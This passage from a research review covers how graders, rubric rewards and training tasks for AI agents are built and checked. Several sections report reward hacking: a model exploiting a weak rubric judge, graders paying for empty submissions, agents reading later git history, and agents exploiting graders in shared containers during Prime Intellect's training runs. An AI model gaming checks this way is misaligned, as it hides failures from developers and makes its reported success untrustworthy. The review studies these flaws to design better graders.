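Careful design can lower these rates much further. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports false-pass rates of at least 45% and 22% for two earlier judges of web tasks and 1% to 8% for a new one. The new judge checks the screenshots most relevant to each criterion and scores the agent's conduct separately from the result. An agent that did everything right but was stopped by a login page because it had no password can get full marks for conduct and none for the result. The new judge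 also ran on a newer model, but Rosset and colleagues credit its design for the improvement. An expert needed three weeks and 32 experiments to build it, while an AI research agent reached about 70% of the expert's quality in a day.

Human experts are the usual standard for checking all of these graders, but their judgments are noisy too. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluator METR asked four maintainers of public projects to review 296 AI-written code changes. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for noise. The adjustment was large because the maintainers accepted only 68% of human-written changes that their projects had already merged.

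Experts are also too slow to score every rollout. *Autorubric* (2026) reports that a model judge cost about $12 over 50 training updates. Each update used 32 prompts with eight answers per prompt, so the judge scored 12,800 answers at about a tenth of a cent each. A person who spent ten minutes on each answer would need more than 2,100 hours, or about a working year.

### Rubrics as rewards

A rubric divides quality into criteria, such as "names the main side effect of the drug". A model judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is usually the weighted share of criteria met. In finance, *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) uses a small, fixed amount of expert time to set the criteria, then combines them with automatic measures of search quality.

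In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions. They compared a weak and a strong judge, using three leading models as the reference. Before training, the weak judge wrongly credited 10.3% of all medical criteria, and the strong judge 4.8%.

| Share of newly earned credit that all three reference models rejected | Weak judge | Strong judge |
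|---|---|---|
| Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Before training, the weak judge agreed with the reference models on 83% of medical criteria. Training reinforces whatever the judge rewards, including its mistakes, so those mistakes became a growing share of what the model learned. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 after 200 updates and then lost a quarter of its improvement. The model trained with the strong judge kept improving and ended at 0.316.

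A better judge doesn't fix a poor rubric. When the reference models compared answers without the rubric, they chose the untrained model's answer on 78.4% of prompts, even though the other model had been trained with the strong judge. Training had made answers more complete but less accurate and less concise. The reference models' choices may also be wrong, but they suggest that the rubric rewarded adding material and penalized mistakes too little.

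Rubric rewards have produced useful gains for research agents. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *QUEST*, trained a 35-billion-parameter model to search the web and write reports, using 1,133 tasks in the reinforcement learning stage. Their first judge gave about half the reports nearly full marks. They then had a judge decide whether each report beat one by a stronger model, and nearly every report lost. Both methods gave too many attempts the same score. The final judge scores the two reports on each criterion and bases the reward on how close the agent's report comes. A second model checks the citations:

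reward = 0.75 × rubric score + 0.25 × rubric score × share of citations that support the claim

Multiplying by the rubric score prevents good citations from making up for a bad report. Reinforcement learning substantially improved report writing but slightly lowered scores on two tests of facts and reasoning. The finished agent scored 48.2% on DeepResearch Bench, compared with 47.0% for OpenAI's research agent. But its training rubrics used the same four main criteria as the benchmark, so it may have partly learned the marking scheme.

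Rubrics may work best when combined with exact checks. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites an experiment in which using rubrics for open questions and exact checks for closed ones beat using either alone. Gupta and Joshi cite another in which training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made a model worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. The judges tested on OSWorld were 73% to 80% accurate, so they would fall short if a similar threshold applied to desktop tasks. Using several judges may not help much, since nine leading ones made such similar errors that together they were worth about two independent votes.

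### Work without a good grader

Good design is hard to score even in programming, where tests are plentiful. Two fixes to the date library can pass the same tests even though one makes later changes harder. The maintainers in METR's study often rejected working code for poor quality, so a reward based only on tests leaves out part of what they look for.

In a negotiation, the agreed price is easy to score, and a second model can play the other side. But the score then measures how well the agent bargains with that model, not whether a real supplier would have accepted the terms or would want to deal with the agent again. Judgement is similarly difficult to grade, because a decision's outcome doesn't reliably show whether it was sensible or reckless.

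Research taste, the ability to choose questions worth studying, is also slow to grade. The coding agent that Luo and colleagues trained needed 60 updates, which would take five years if each score took a month to arrive. Making more attempts at once would not shorten the wait, because each update should use attempts by the latest version of the model. Xie and colleagues faced a shorter delay. Scoring a report took four minutes on average and up to 30, so they let training continue with whichever reports had scores. That works for a delay of minutes, but after several months the attempts would come from a model very different from the one being trained. Developers can use an early substitute, such as a reviewer's opinion of a research plan, but then the agent learns to satisfy the reviewer.

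### Partial credit on long tasks

A single pass-or-fail score on a long task can rank agents misleadingly. *Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma et al., 2026) describes an office task in which an agent reads emails and compiles a checklist across ten files. The grader compares the result with one reference file and returns 0 or 1. A leading model scored 0, while two weaker models scored 1.

Partial credit gives more feedback but can hide a fatal mistake. Shi and colleagues at the data company Scale AI changed the most important number in the correct document for each of 38 tasks. None of the 38 grading programs failed the altered document; 25 gave it full marks, and the other 13 deducted between 0.4% and 10.7%. Some graders also give credit for no work. In *EvoCowork* (2026), a set of 240 office tasks, the graders for 15 spreadsheet tasks gave an empty submission a score between 0.05 and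 0.20. An agent that rarely succeeds could learn to collect small rewards like these. Shi and colleagues recommend requiring the essential facts for a pass and giving partial credit only for the rest.

Model judges can also add random variation to scores. Scale AI's judge gave three identical copies of one output scores of 0.0, 0.125 and 0.175. If these were a group of three rollouts, GRPO would assign them advantages of −1.36, +0.34 and +1.02, as if the copies differed in quality.

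### Tasks that only look long

Many open tasks avoid these problems because they are shorter than they seem. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (Huang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) measures the depth of command-line tasks, meaning the number of turns that must happen in sequence because the agent needs to read the result of one command to choose the next. A task with 200 independent operations can have a depth of one, since a single script can do them all.

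One study sampled 734 tasks from four machine-generated sets and two that people wrote or reviewed. It gave two models a stated limit on turns, from 1 to 80, and recorded the lowest limit at which either model passed each task.

| Set | Tasks solved / sampled | Median turns without a limit | Median depth | Solved tasks with a depth of 3 or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TMax (generated) | 94 / 100 | 5 | 1 | 100% |
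| SETA (generated) | 91 / 100 | 5 | 1 | 98% |
| FACET (generated) | 53 / 210 | 7 | 2 | 92% |
| RST (generated) | 58 / 200 | 7 | 2 | 79% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (human) | 37 / 39 | 8 | 1 | 89% |
| TerminalWorld (human) | 68 / 85 | 9 | 1 | 90% |

Of the solved generated tasks, 94% needed no more than three turns. The number of turns an agent takes is a poor guide to how many a task needs, since agents took a reported average of 16.3 turns on TMax, which supplies about half of the 28,600 command-line tasks in Prime Intellect's collection. The difficulty labels that models assigned while writing tasks were almost unrelated to pass rates, but greater depth did predict lower pass rates, even among tasks with the same amount of work.

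The 94% figure covers fewer than half of the generated tasks in the sample, because the method can't measure a task that neither model solves. Some of the unsolved tasks may be deep, and others may be broken. The human-made sets were also mostly shallow.

Deep tasks take longer to attempt and use more context. Huang and colleagues built 105 deep tasks, with a median depth of 40 among those solved. A successful attempt typically took about 13 minutes and ended with 67,000 tokens of context, compared with one or two minutes and 7,000 to 19,000 tokens for existing task sets. Success is also rarer because a model must pass every stage, and small differences in how often models pass each stage add up over a long task. The best model passed each stage about 88% of the time and completed all six stages in 47% of attempts, while the weakest passed 74% and completed 16%. If a grader passed 10% of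 failures and failed 15% of successes, failures would make up about 12% of the attempts it passed for the best model and 38% for the weakest.

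## Tasks made from existing code and web pages

Public code can supply hundreds of thousands of agent tasks, because software projects keep their past versions and often have tests that check the code. Web pages can supply questions with known answers for agents that search. Most of the raw material is filtered out. One large project kept about one in 900 of the code changes it started with, and another company's checks then removed four fifths of those. Office work is much harder to turn into tasks, because it usually leaves a finished document but no way to check a new attempt.

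### From a merged change to a task

The leap-year fix entered the date library as a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers reviewed and merged. Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-rebench V2*, describe an automatic system that turns such changes into tasks in 20 programming languages. On the date library it would work like this:

1. The system splits the change by file name into the developer's correction and the new leap-year tests.
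2. It restores the repository to the version just before the merge, so the crash is back.
3. A setup agent builds a container. It reads the project's files, installs the software they need, runs the existing tests and uses the error messages to try again.
4. The system adds the leap-year tests and runs the full test suite. The new tests should fail.
5. It adds the developer's correction and runs everything again. At least one failing test must now pass, and the results must be the same in three repeats.
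6. Three language models read the bug report, and all of them must find it clear enough to work from.

The system runs the setup agent once per repository and reuses the result for that repository's other changes. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes a similar process for its 24,667 coding tasks, which started from millions of bug reports paired with fixes. That process also requires that the fix not break any test that passed before.

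The agent must then have no access to the correction or the tests. In Git, the program that stores a repository's versions, the command `git log --all` may list the later change that fixed the bug. In *Immersion in the GitHub Universe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore delete every trace of later history before an attempt starts. Prime Intellect also withholds the tests and grading scripts until the attempt is over, unlike two of the public collections it adopted. It considers this a partial defence, since the grader still runs in the container where the agent worked. It has seen agents exploit such gaps in its own training runs and plans to move grading to a separate container.

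### Where the candidates are lost

Badertdinov and colleagues counted what was left after each stage.

| Stage | Pull requests | Repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Collected from GitHub | 29.5 million | 145,306 |
| Include tests | 8.6 million | 101,958 |
| Also linked to a bug report | 805,598 | 50,797 |
| From sufficiently active repositories | 583,809 | 21,692 |
| A test fails before the fix and passes after it | 41,349 | 4,006 |
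| Clear bug report | 33,049 | 3,701 |
| Same result in three runs | 32,079 | 3,617 |

The stage that ran the code removed 93% of the candidates that reached it, mostly because the setup agent, which had one try at each repository, got only about a fifth of them working. On a sample of 103 tasks, the best setup agent succeeded 27% of the time with one try and 63% with ten. Each try costs about 9 cents in model use, so a developer who paid for more tries could get many more tasks from the same code. The later steps use more resources. Checking the candidates took about 26,400 hours of machine time, and the finished containers fill 26 terabytes.

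Requiring a linked bug report also removed nine tenths of the pull requests that had tests. Badertdinov and colleagues recovered more than 120,000 tasks by having a model write the missing problem descriptions from the pull requests. Of 509 such descriptions checked, 23% revealed some detail of the solution, though only 2.4% gave it away outright.

Zhao and colleagues also had agents write missing tests. They built Scale-SWE from 6 million pull requests to Python projects. A model screened these down to about 1 million, and 100,000 became tasks. The agent that writes the task description sees the tests first, so it can name any new function they call. This should keep some correct solutions from being marked as failures. Four doctoral students checked 100 of the tasks and found 94 valid.

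The share of candidates that become usable tasks depends on the filtering rules. *SWE-Next* (2026) kept 2,308 of 102,582 candidates (2.2%) because it required each change to improve some test results and worsen none. Even so, the supply of tasks has grown very quickly. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) offered 2,438 working tasks from 11 repositories, along with 64,689 bug reports that had no working environment. Fourteen months later, *SWE-Universe* reported 807,693 environments.

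### Planted bugs and forum questions

A developer can also make tasks by breaking working code on purpose. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) first got a repository running, then introduced bugs and kept those that made a passing test fail. In the date library, a program might delete the condition that handles leap years. Because many tasks share one container, 50,137 tasks from 128 Python repositories needed only 295 gigabytes of storage. They cost $1,360 and took about 20 hours of one researcher's time.

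| How the bug is made | Candidates that break a test | Tasks | Success after training on this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model adds a bug to a function | 56.0% | 17,887 | 5.7% |
| A program alters the code, for example by removing a loop | 40.2% | 15,641 | 8.6% |
| Several of these bugs are combined | 96.9% | 10,092 | not tested |
| A model rewrites a function from its description | 35.0% | 4,173 | 8.8% |
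| A model undoes an old pull request | 33.8% | 2,344 | 9.2% |

The last column shows how a 7-billion-parameter model scored on SWE-bench Verified, the screened 500-task version of SWE-bench, after it was trained to imitate a stronger model's successful attempts at 1,000 tasks of one kind. The margins of error are 1.5 to 1.8 points, so the three best kinds are about equal. Bugs that a model added on request were the most numerous, but training on them helped least.

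Xiaomi's *CodeMidas* builds tasks from things a program already does, so it needs neither a bug nor a pull request. Its agents choose a behaviour, describe it, and write tests by running the original code. It made 5,545 tasks from 3,185 codebases, fewer than two per codebase, whereas SWE-smith made nearly 400 per repository. If new environments help an agent more than new tasks, as He and colleagues found, CodeMidas's smaller set may be more useful than its size suggests.

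Forum questions need more invention because a question on the programming site Stack Overflow may have an accepted answer, but it has no container or tests. For the Terminal-Lego collection, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, had Claude Opus 4.6 turn each question into an instruction, create input files, write a solution based on the accepted answer, and then write tests and a recipe for the container. Another model reviewed the tests. The system ran the solution and kept the task if the tests passed.

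Of 36,846 candidates, 15,389 (41.8%) passed validation. The solution failed the tests in 24.0% of cases, the run exceeded a time limit in 22.6%, and the container did not build in 11.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 88.7% of the remaining tasks, so many are probably too easy to give a leading model any training signal. Mined bugs are harder. The best of seven models tested on a sample of SWE-rebench V2 solved 25.2% in a single attempt, although faulty tasks account for some of the failures.

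### What later checks removed

Prime Intellect reran several public task collections on its own machines. It required each task's original fix to pass the tests and, for some collections, also checked that the tests failed when the code was left unchanged.

| Collection | Tasks before | Tasks after | Kept | Filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-rebench V2 | 32,079 | 6,275 | 20% | Removed whole languages with broken containers, then tasks that did not pass consistently in two runs of the fix |
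| Multi-SWE | 4,703 | 2,232 | 47% | Two runs of the fix, then removal of tasks that passed with no edits |
| Scale-SWE | 20,181 | 17,202 | 85% | General validation, with no breakdown of the losses |
| SWE-Lego | 4,432 | 4,323 | 98% | Runs of the fix, with up to ten retries |
| R2E-Gym | 4,578 | 4,522 | 99% | Runs of the fix, with up to ten retries |

The percentages are a poor ranking of quality because the filters differ. SWE-rebench V2 lost entire programming languages, and rebuilding the containers for those languages might recover many of the tasks. The 20,181 Scale-SWE tasks are about a fifth of the 100,000 that Zhao and colleagues describe.

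SWE-rebench V2 lost many tasks even though each had given the same result three times for its makers. This may be partly because tasks break over time. Badertdinov and colleagues warn that a saved container can still depend on outside packages and network services that change or disappear. The common faults Prime Intellect found include outdated expected outputs and tests that need the network.

Even a task that passes these checks can reward a wrong answer. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) gives an example from SWE-Gym in which a model's patch to the data library pandas passed every original test even though it ignored the `into` option. A further test exposed the error. The paper concludes that neither a task's pass rate nor the reward during training can show that the task's tests accept only correct fixes.

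### Questions built backwards from web pages

Developers make search tasks by starting with the answer. An agent might read a page about a little-known lighthouse, look up its engineer, and find the engineer's home town and a bridge the engineer also built. It could then write a question asking which lighthouse was built by an engineer from that town who also built that bridge. Another agent then has to search for the answer.

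DeepSeek made most of its 50,275 search tasks from web pages. It picked obscure people, places and things from a large collection of pages. An agent researched each one with search tools, then wrote a question and answer. Developers could set how widely and how deeply the agent searched. Several differently configured agents then tried to answer the question. A checking agent, which could also search, kept the question only if the original answer was right and all the attempted answers were verifiably wrong. DeepSeek added other questions from its existing training data and scored those with rubrics.

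Discarding every question that an agent answered correctly makes the set difficult, perhaps too difficult for a model early in training. To get a training signal, the model has to do better than the agents that tried the questions, or make many more attempts than they did.

Live web pages also change, which can make a question unanswerable or an old answer wrong. BrowseComp-Plus, one of the test sets in Prime Intellect's collection, avoids this by giving agents a fixed library of 100,195 web documents and a tool to search it. The drawback is that agents never have to deal with the open web.

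### Rebuilding existing software

In 2025, Barnett and colleagues proposed *replication training*, in which an agent receives a detailed specification of an existing program and has to rebuild it so that it behaves identically. They suggested starting with small command-line tools, such as encryption programs, and moving on to websites, professional software and games. They argued that software is abundant online, as text was for pretraining, and that the original program gives an objective standard for judging the copy. Long rebuilding tasks would also train an agent to read instructions closely, notice earlier mistakes and keep working until everything is right.

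They also acknowledged that thorough tests take a lot of engineering work, and that programmers rarely need an exact copy of existing software outside jobs such as moving an old system to a new language. They doubted that the method would make agents good at management or planning outside software. They still expected it to become the next main approach, and their business would benefit if it did.

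Later work has confirmed that the tests take a lot of compute to produce. In *ProgramGym*, Yang, Bao and colleagues (2026) used 137 billion tokens to build 1,648 environments in which an agent rebuilds a program, or about 83 million tokens per environment. They drew the programs from a pool of 30,459 repositories. Agents wrote an average of 404 tests for each program. The system removed tests that the original program failed, that gave different results when repeated, or that a dummy program could pass. The remaining tests covered 73% of the original program on average, so a copy could pass them all and still be wrong in the rest.

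Hidden tests are especially important here because an agent can match the visible examples without reproducing the original program's behavior. In *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains*, one agent's program for repairing robot descriptions passed all six visible examples but crashed on a hidden input with a category that did not appear in those examples.

The usual test of this skill is *ProgramBench* (2026), in which an agent gets a working program and its documentation and must rebuild the program without looking up the source code or wrapping the original. None of the models in its first evaluation fully rebuilt any of the 200 programs. After training to imitate successful attempts from ProgramGym's environments, a 27-billion-parameter model passed 42.8% of the tests, up from 34.9%, but the share of programs on which it passed at least 95% of the tests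 fell from 3.5% to 1.5%.

Changing the model's working method helped more than training it. When Yang and colleagues had the untrained model alternate between building and reviewing for up to five rounds, it passed 55.7% of the tests. The trained model passed 56.3% with the same method. Training added eight points in the simpler setup but only 0.6 points in this one, so there is only weak evidence so far that replication tasks improve the model itself.

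Other developers are trying larger and more varied rebuilding tasks. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) has agents reconstruct whole projects. It rates each environment by multiplying scores for validity, size and how closely its parts depend on each other, so a large project with unreliable tests gets a low rating. *SWE-Recreation* (Xu and Yu, 2026) tested agents on 54 websites and phone apps that the agents could explore only through the screen, pointer and keyboard. The best of five leading systems fully reproduced 22.9% of the required behaviour.

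### Gains from training on mined and planted tasks

Training on tasks from existing material has produced large gains, mostly by having a smaller model imitate a stronger one's attempts.

| Tasks | Attempts imitated | Model trained | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | 5,016 | Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | SWE-bench Verified | 6.8% | 40.2% |
| Scale-SWE | 71,498 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | SWE-bench Verified | 22.0% | 64.0% |
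| Terminal-Lego | 15,300 | Qwen3-32B | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 3.4% | 24.3% |

Zhao and colleagues also compared three collections, using the same model and the same method of collecting attempts. Training on SWE-Gym's 2,400 real bugs gave 54.8%. SWE-smith gave about the same, 54.6%, although it has some 50,000 planted bugs and more than ten times as many repositories as SWE-Gym. Scale-SWE gave 64.0%. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to real-world data, but the amount of data probably helped too. At five attempts per task, SWE-Gym could have supplied at most about 12,000 examples, a sixth as many as Scale-SWE supplied.

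Results from imitation also depend on which model made the attempts. With the same 8,100 Terminal-Lego tasks, a student model that imitated Claude Opus 4.6 scored 15.5%, while one that imitated the weaker DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 20.6%. DeepSeek-V3.2 looked at files and checked its work more often, which gave the student more useful behavior to copy. Imitation scores therefore don't measure how good the tasks would be for reinforcement learning.

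There is less direct evidence on reinforcement learning. *CodeMidas* found that its trained agent explored the code more and checked its work in more ways. Alibaba used the *SWE-Universe* environments for both reinforcement learning and an earlier training stage, and its model then scored 75.3% on SWE-bench Verified. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 73.1% on the same benchmark and 51.4% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. Both models had a lot of other training, so these scores don't measure how much the mined tasks contributed.

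### The limits of existing material

Public code probably still holds many unused tasks. In Badertdinov and colleagues' filtered group, 7% of pull requests became working tasks. At that rate, all 8.6 million pull requests with tests would yield about 600,000 tasks, slightly fewer than Alibaba has already built. More setup attempts or model-written tests could raise that number. Planted bugs can add almost unlimited tasks, but only in repositories that already run, so the supply of repositories is the tighter limit. Most of these systems also require a project to fit in one container, which excludes software that depends on several services or outside databases.

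Office work lacks most of the information that makes this conversion possible. A repository preserves the state before a change, the change itself and often a test of the result, but an accountant's finished report doesn't show which ledgers and emails went into it, what the client asked for, or which mistakes would have made it unacceptable. A developer can give an agent the report to read, but has to reconstruct the starting files and write a grader before the agent can practise the work.

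Research papers are relatively easy to turn into tasks because they describe their methods and results. Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) turn them into replication tasks in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, but they have to grade the work with automatically generated rubrics. Business software needs even more reconstruction. Microsoft's *Echoverse TechReport 2* (2026) describes rebuilding an application around a database that the developers control, so they can reset it after each attempt and grade the records the agent changed.

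Experts can write the missing parts by hand. Mercor (2026), which sells such tasks, used 1,928 of them to train a 397-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning. The model's success rate on separate tests of professional work rose from 16.1% to 27.3%. Models therefore seem able to learn office skills from a fairly small number of good tasks, but people had to write each one.

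## Environments and tasks written by AI models

An AI model can write a working practice environment, with its own tools and rules, for about a dollar, and agents trained in such environments do better on tests they have not seen. A model can write tasks that it usually fails, because setting and checking a problem can be much easier than solving it. But a model can't supply facts it never learned about real software or offices, so several recent systems start from real files or running programs.

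### From a topic to a graded task

DeepSeek had an agent write practice material for work other than coding and search. The result was 1,827 environments with 4,417 tasks. The published example is a trip planner, and *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes the steps:

1. The agent gets a topic, a command line and a search tool. It finds or makes up data on the topic, such as hotels and restaurants, and stores the data in a database.
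2. It writes the tools as small programs. The trip planner has 15, including one that lists a city's hotels and one that submits the finished plan.
3. It writes an easy task, a program that solves the task and a program that checks the answer. The solving program can call the tools and calculate with the results, but it can't read the database directly. If it succeeds, the tools are enough to do the task.
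4. It runs the checker on the solution. If the solution fails, the agent corrects one program or the other.
5. It makes the task harder in stages, updating both programs and adding tools where necessary.
6. DeepSeek trains a model on the tasks and keeps those that the model solves at least once in 100 attempts.

The finished task is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating a city, hotel, restaurant or attraction. Some limits depend on earlier choices. For example, if the second night's hotel costs 800 yuan or more, that day's two restaurants must cost less than 350 yuan together and each be rated at least 4.0, and the attraction ticket must cost less than 120 yuan. An agent has to search through many combinations to find a valid plan, but a program can check a plan with a few look-ups.

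The last step removes tasks that no attempt passes, but it doesn't detect loopholes in the checker. If 2% of attempts at an impossible task found a loophole, the chance of at least one pass in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%, and DeepSeek would probably keep the task.

DeepSeek tested whether the practice transfers by taking a version of V3.2 that had only imitated examples and training it with reinforcement learning on these tasks alone. Its scores rose on three tests of tool use with unfamiliar tools (τ²-bench, MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe), though DeepSeek plots the gains without stating their size. An earlier model that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning on only code and search did not improve on these tests. That comparison is less controlled because the model was trained separately, but it suggests that coding practice doesn't teach tool use in general.

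### Other collections written as code

*EnvScaler* (Song, Chang and colleagues, 2026) builds environments from existing lists of requests to AI assistants. Given a request to move a flight, for example, a model works out what booking software the request assumes, plans the software's data, rules and tools, and writes it as a Python program. To test each environment, one agent makes 100 calls to its tools, including deliberate mistakes such as trying to delete a file that doesn't exist. Another agent reads the code and the changes in the data, and judges whether each response was right. Song and colleagues kept the 191 environments that scored at least 85%, which have about 19 tools each.

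They then generated about 7,000 tasks. For each one, a model writes a starting database, a request and a list of conditions, with a short program to check each condition at the end of the task. The reward is the share of conditions met. Unlike DeepSeek, they don't require a worked solution, so some tasks may be impossible. The 85% threshold also lets in environments where up to 15 of the 100 test calls went wrong.

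An 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, imitated a larger model's attempts in 140 of the environments and then trained with reinforcement learning in the other 51.

| Test of tool use | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning as well | Reinforcement learning alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL, multi-turn | 28.9 | 37.0 | 41.9 | 37.6 |
| τ-bench | 38.2 | 41.4 | 44.8 | 42.3 |
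| ACEBench-Agent | 60.0 | 71.7 | 72.5 | 63.1 |

The last column corrects an apparent error in the paper, which swaps the τ-bench and ACEBench-Agent headings for that experiment. Reinforcement learning alone did as well as imitation on two of the tests. It helped a 1.7-billion-parameter model much less, with gains of 0.3 to 2.4 points, probably because a weak model rarely finds a good approach by chance.

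Agent World Model is larger, with more than 1,000 environments. Every tool call runs a query on the environment's database, so a program can compare the records before and after the agent acts. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of simulated text environments, reports that training on this collection with GRPO improved results on BFCL and on tests unlike the training tasks.

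*Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-Horizon Work Agents* (autumn 2026), from Tencent and Fudan University, introduces WorkForge, a system that creates office tasks. It starts with experts' descriptions of how they work. A teacher, for instance, might describe marking a test and grouping the students' mistakes. An agent searches the web for files that fit the description and puts an average of 42 in a folder. The system records facts from the files, and a model uses them to write the task, a hidden plan for solving it and about 22 checks.

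| Collection | Size | Model trained | Training | Change on outside tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's general-agent tasks | 1,827 environments, 4,417 tasks | An early version of DeepSeek-V3.2 | Reinforcement learning | Gains on three tests, size not stated |
| EnvScaler | 191 environments, about 7,000 tasks | Qwen3-8B | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | BFCL multi-turn: 28.9 to 41.9 |
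| Agent World Model | More than 1,000 environments | Several, including one with 14 billion parameters | Reinforcement learning | Gains on BFCL and others |
| WorkForge | 16,665 environments | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base | Imitation | GDPval: 45.5 to 73.6 |

WorkForge's result, which looks the most impressive, came from a model that had only been pretrained, so imitation had to teach it both how to act as an agent and how to do office work. Qwen3.5-27B had already been trained as an agent, and its score on GDPval, a test of professional documents and other deliverables, rose only from 79.4 to 82.4. In the same evaluation, EnvScaler's 8-billion-parameter model scored 15.0 on GDPval and Agent World Model's 14-billion-parameter model scored 24.5. The evaluation doesn't include their scores before training, so their practice may have helped, but it was clearly not enough for office work.

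Models can also write whole websites for agents to practice on. *MintAct* (Gao, Tian et al., 2026) describes how Apple trains agents to use phones, computers and the web. For some of the web training, agents use replays of recorded visits to real sites. When a site must change in response to the agent's actions, a separate coding agent writes the pages and the program behind them. Both the replays and the written sites run locally, which avoids slow connections and sites that block bots.

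### Tasks that adapt to the agent

A task generator can aim for the right difficulty by having a model attempt each task before accepting it. In Prime Intellect's *General Agent* (2026), GLM-5.1 writes each task and GPT-5-mini attempts it 20 times. GLM-5.1 must also supply a solution, and the checker must fail on the starting database and pass after the solution runs.

Each topic has five levels of difficulty. The writer starts with a simple task, such as booking a Swedish massage at a day spa, and makes it harder by adding conditions, records, distracting tools or spelling mistakes. If attempts at the task pass too often or too rarely for its level, the writer tries again. The system produced 4,504 tasks on 1,040 topics.

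| Level | GPT-5-mini's success rate | GLM-5.1's success rate | Steps in the supplied solution | Records in the database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93% | 96% | 2.5 | 10 |
| 1 | 76% | 93% | 8.7 | 23 |
| 2 | 60% | 90% | 13.3 | 240 |
| 3 | 41% | 86% | 17.2 | 323 |
| 4 | 25% | 79% | 20.5 | 437 |

At the hardest level of the spa topic, a pregnant customer with a limited budget asks for a massage with soft pressure. GLM-5.1 usually books the "Prenatal Massage", which the database lists as medium pressure, but the checker requires the couples massage, which is light. This teaches an agent to read the records carefully, though a real spa might well recommend the prenatal massage. Another level may be faulty because Prime Intellect describes its budget as $195, while the customer's request gives $200. If the checker uses the lower figure, it will reject a valid booking for $198.

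In an early test, a 30-billion-parameter model's success rate on the tasks it trained on rose from 30% to about 70% over 200 updates. Another model trained by imitating 4,417 of GLM-5.1's attempts, and its BFCL score rose from 18.9% to 52.3%, though it had only been pretrained before that. The tasks were fixed before either model trained, so their difficulty suited GPT-5-mini but may not have suited the models being trained.

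Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Envs-FORGE*, measure the learner itself. They start with 100 command-line tasks and estimate the learner's success rate p on each. A program then chooses whether to make the task harder, easier or merely different, and whether to change it in depth or in breadth. It predicts the success rate p′ after each change and picks the change with the highest score:

score = exp(−(p′ − 0.5)² ÷ (2 × 0.2²))

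The program scores each possible version of a task by the learner's predicted success rate, and the score is highest at 50%. It assumes that an in-depth change moves the rate by 25 points and a change in breadth by about 16. If the learner passes a task 10% of the time, an easier in-depth version has a predicted rate of 35% and scores 0.75. A different version of the same difficulty stays at 10% and scores 0.14, so the program selects the easier one. A model then rewrites the instructions, files, solution, tests and container together, and Wu and colleagues accept the result only if the new solution passes the new tests.

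Training a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on 100 of these environments raised its success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 23.0% to 29.4%. The best method that treats every starting task the same way reached 27.3%, so most of the gain came from having 100 working environments. Adapting the environments added the other 2.1 points, or about two of the benchmark's 89 tasks. Training on the adapted environments also raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 73.4% to 77.1%.

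*EnvHarness* (Huang, Wang et al., 2026) keeps the original environment and its human-built grader, and changes only how the agent encounters them. In one task from ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, the agent must put a clean mug on a desk. The system can hide the mug in a drawer before the agent starts, cut the description of the room to two sentences, or add a second job, such as heating a potato. A model checks the agent's attempts for a weakness, writes a change that targets it, and has the agent try again. It discards changes that make the task impossible or too easy.

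The largest improvement was 9.0 points, from 61.4% to 70.4% on unfamiliar kinds of household task. The system wrote short pieces of advice based on the practice attempts, and the agent used the advice on new tasks, with no change to the model's weights. The 61.4% result came from using advice from the unmodified environments, and it varied by about four points across three runs. The advice also raised success on SWE-bench Verified from 49.9% to 52.6% and cut the average number of steps from 55.0 to 49.6.

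With reinforcement learning, the results were mixed. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 87.9% on familiar kinds of household task after training in the modified environments, compared with 81.4% after training in the originals. On unfamiliar kinds, it scored slightly lower with the modified environments, at 88.8% compared with 89.6%. On WebShop, its success rate rose from 66.0% to 67.4%. Modifying environments is a promising way to get more use out of good graders, but there is still little evidence that it improves reinforcement learning.

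### Language models that play the environment

A developer can also have a language model simulate the environment instead of writing code for it. The model reads the agent's action and what has happened so far, then writes what the agent would see next, such as a web page or an error message. It can stand in for a service that the developer knows only from its documentation.

*ASTRA* (2026), from the Chinese company Beike, collected documentation for 19,036 tools. When it can't run the real tool, a model makes up the response, using a record of the session to stay consistent. The simulation also includes failures, with 20% of the calls deliberately made to fail. Beike used these sessions only to produce attempts for another model to imitate. For reinforcement learning, it switched to environments written as code, because long training runs need predictable responses and reliable rewards.

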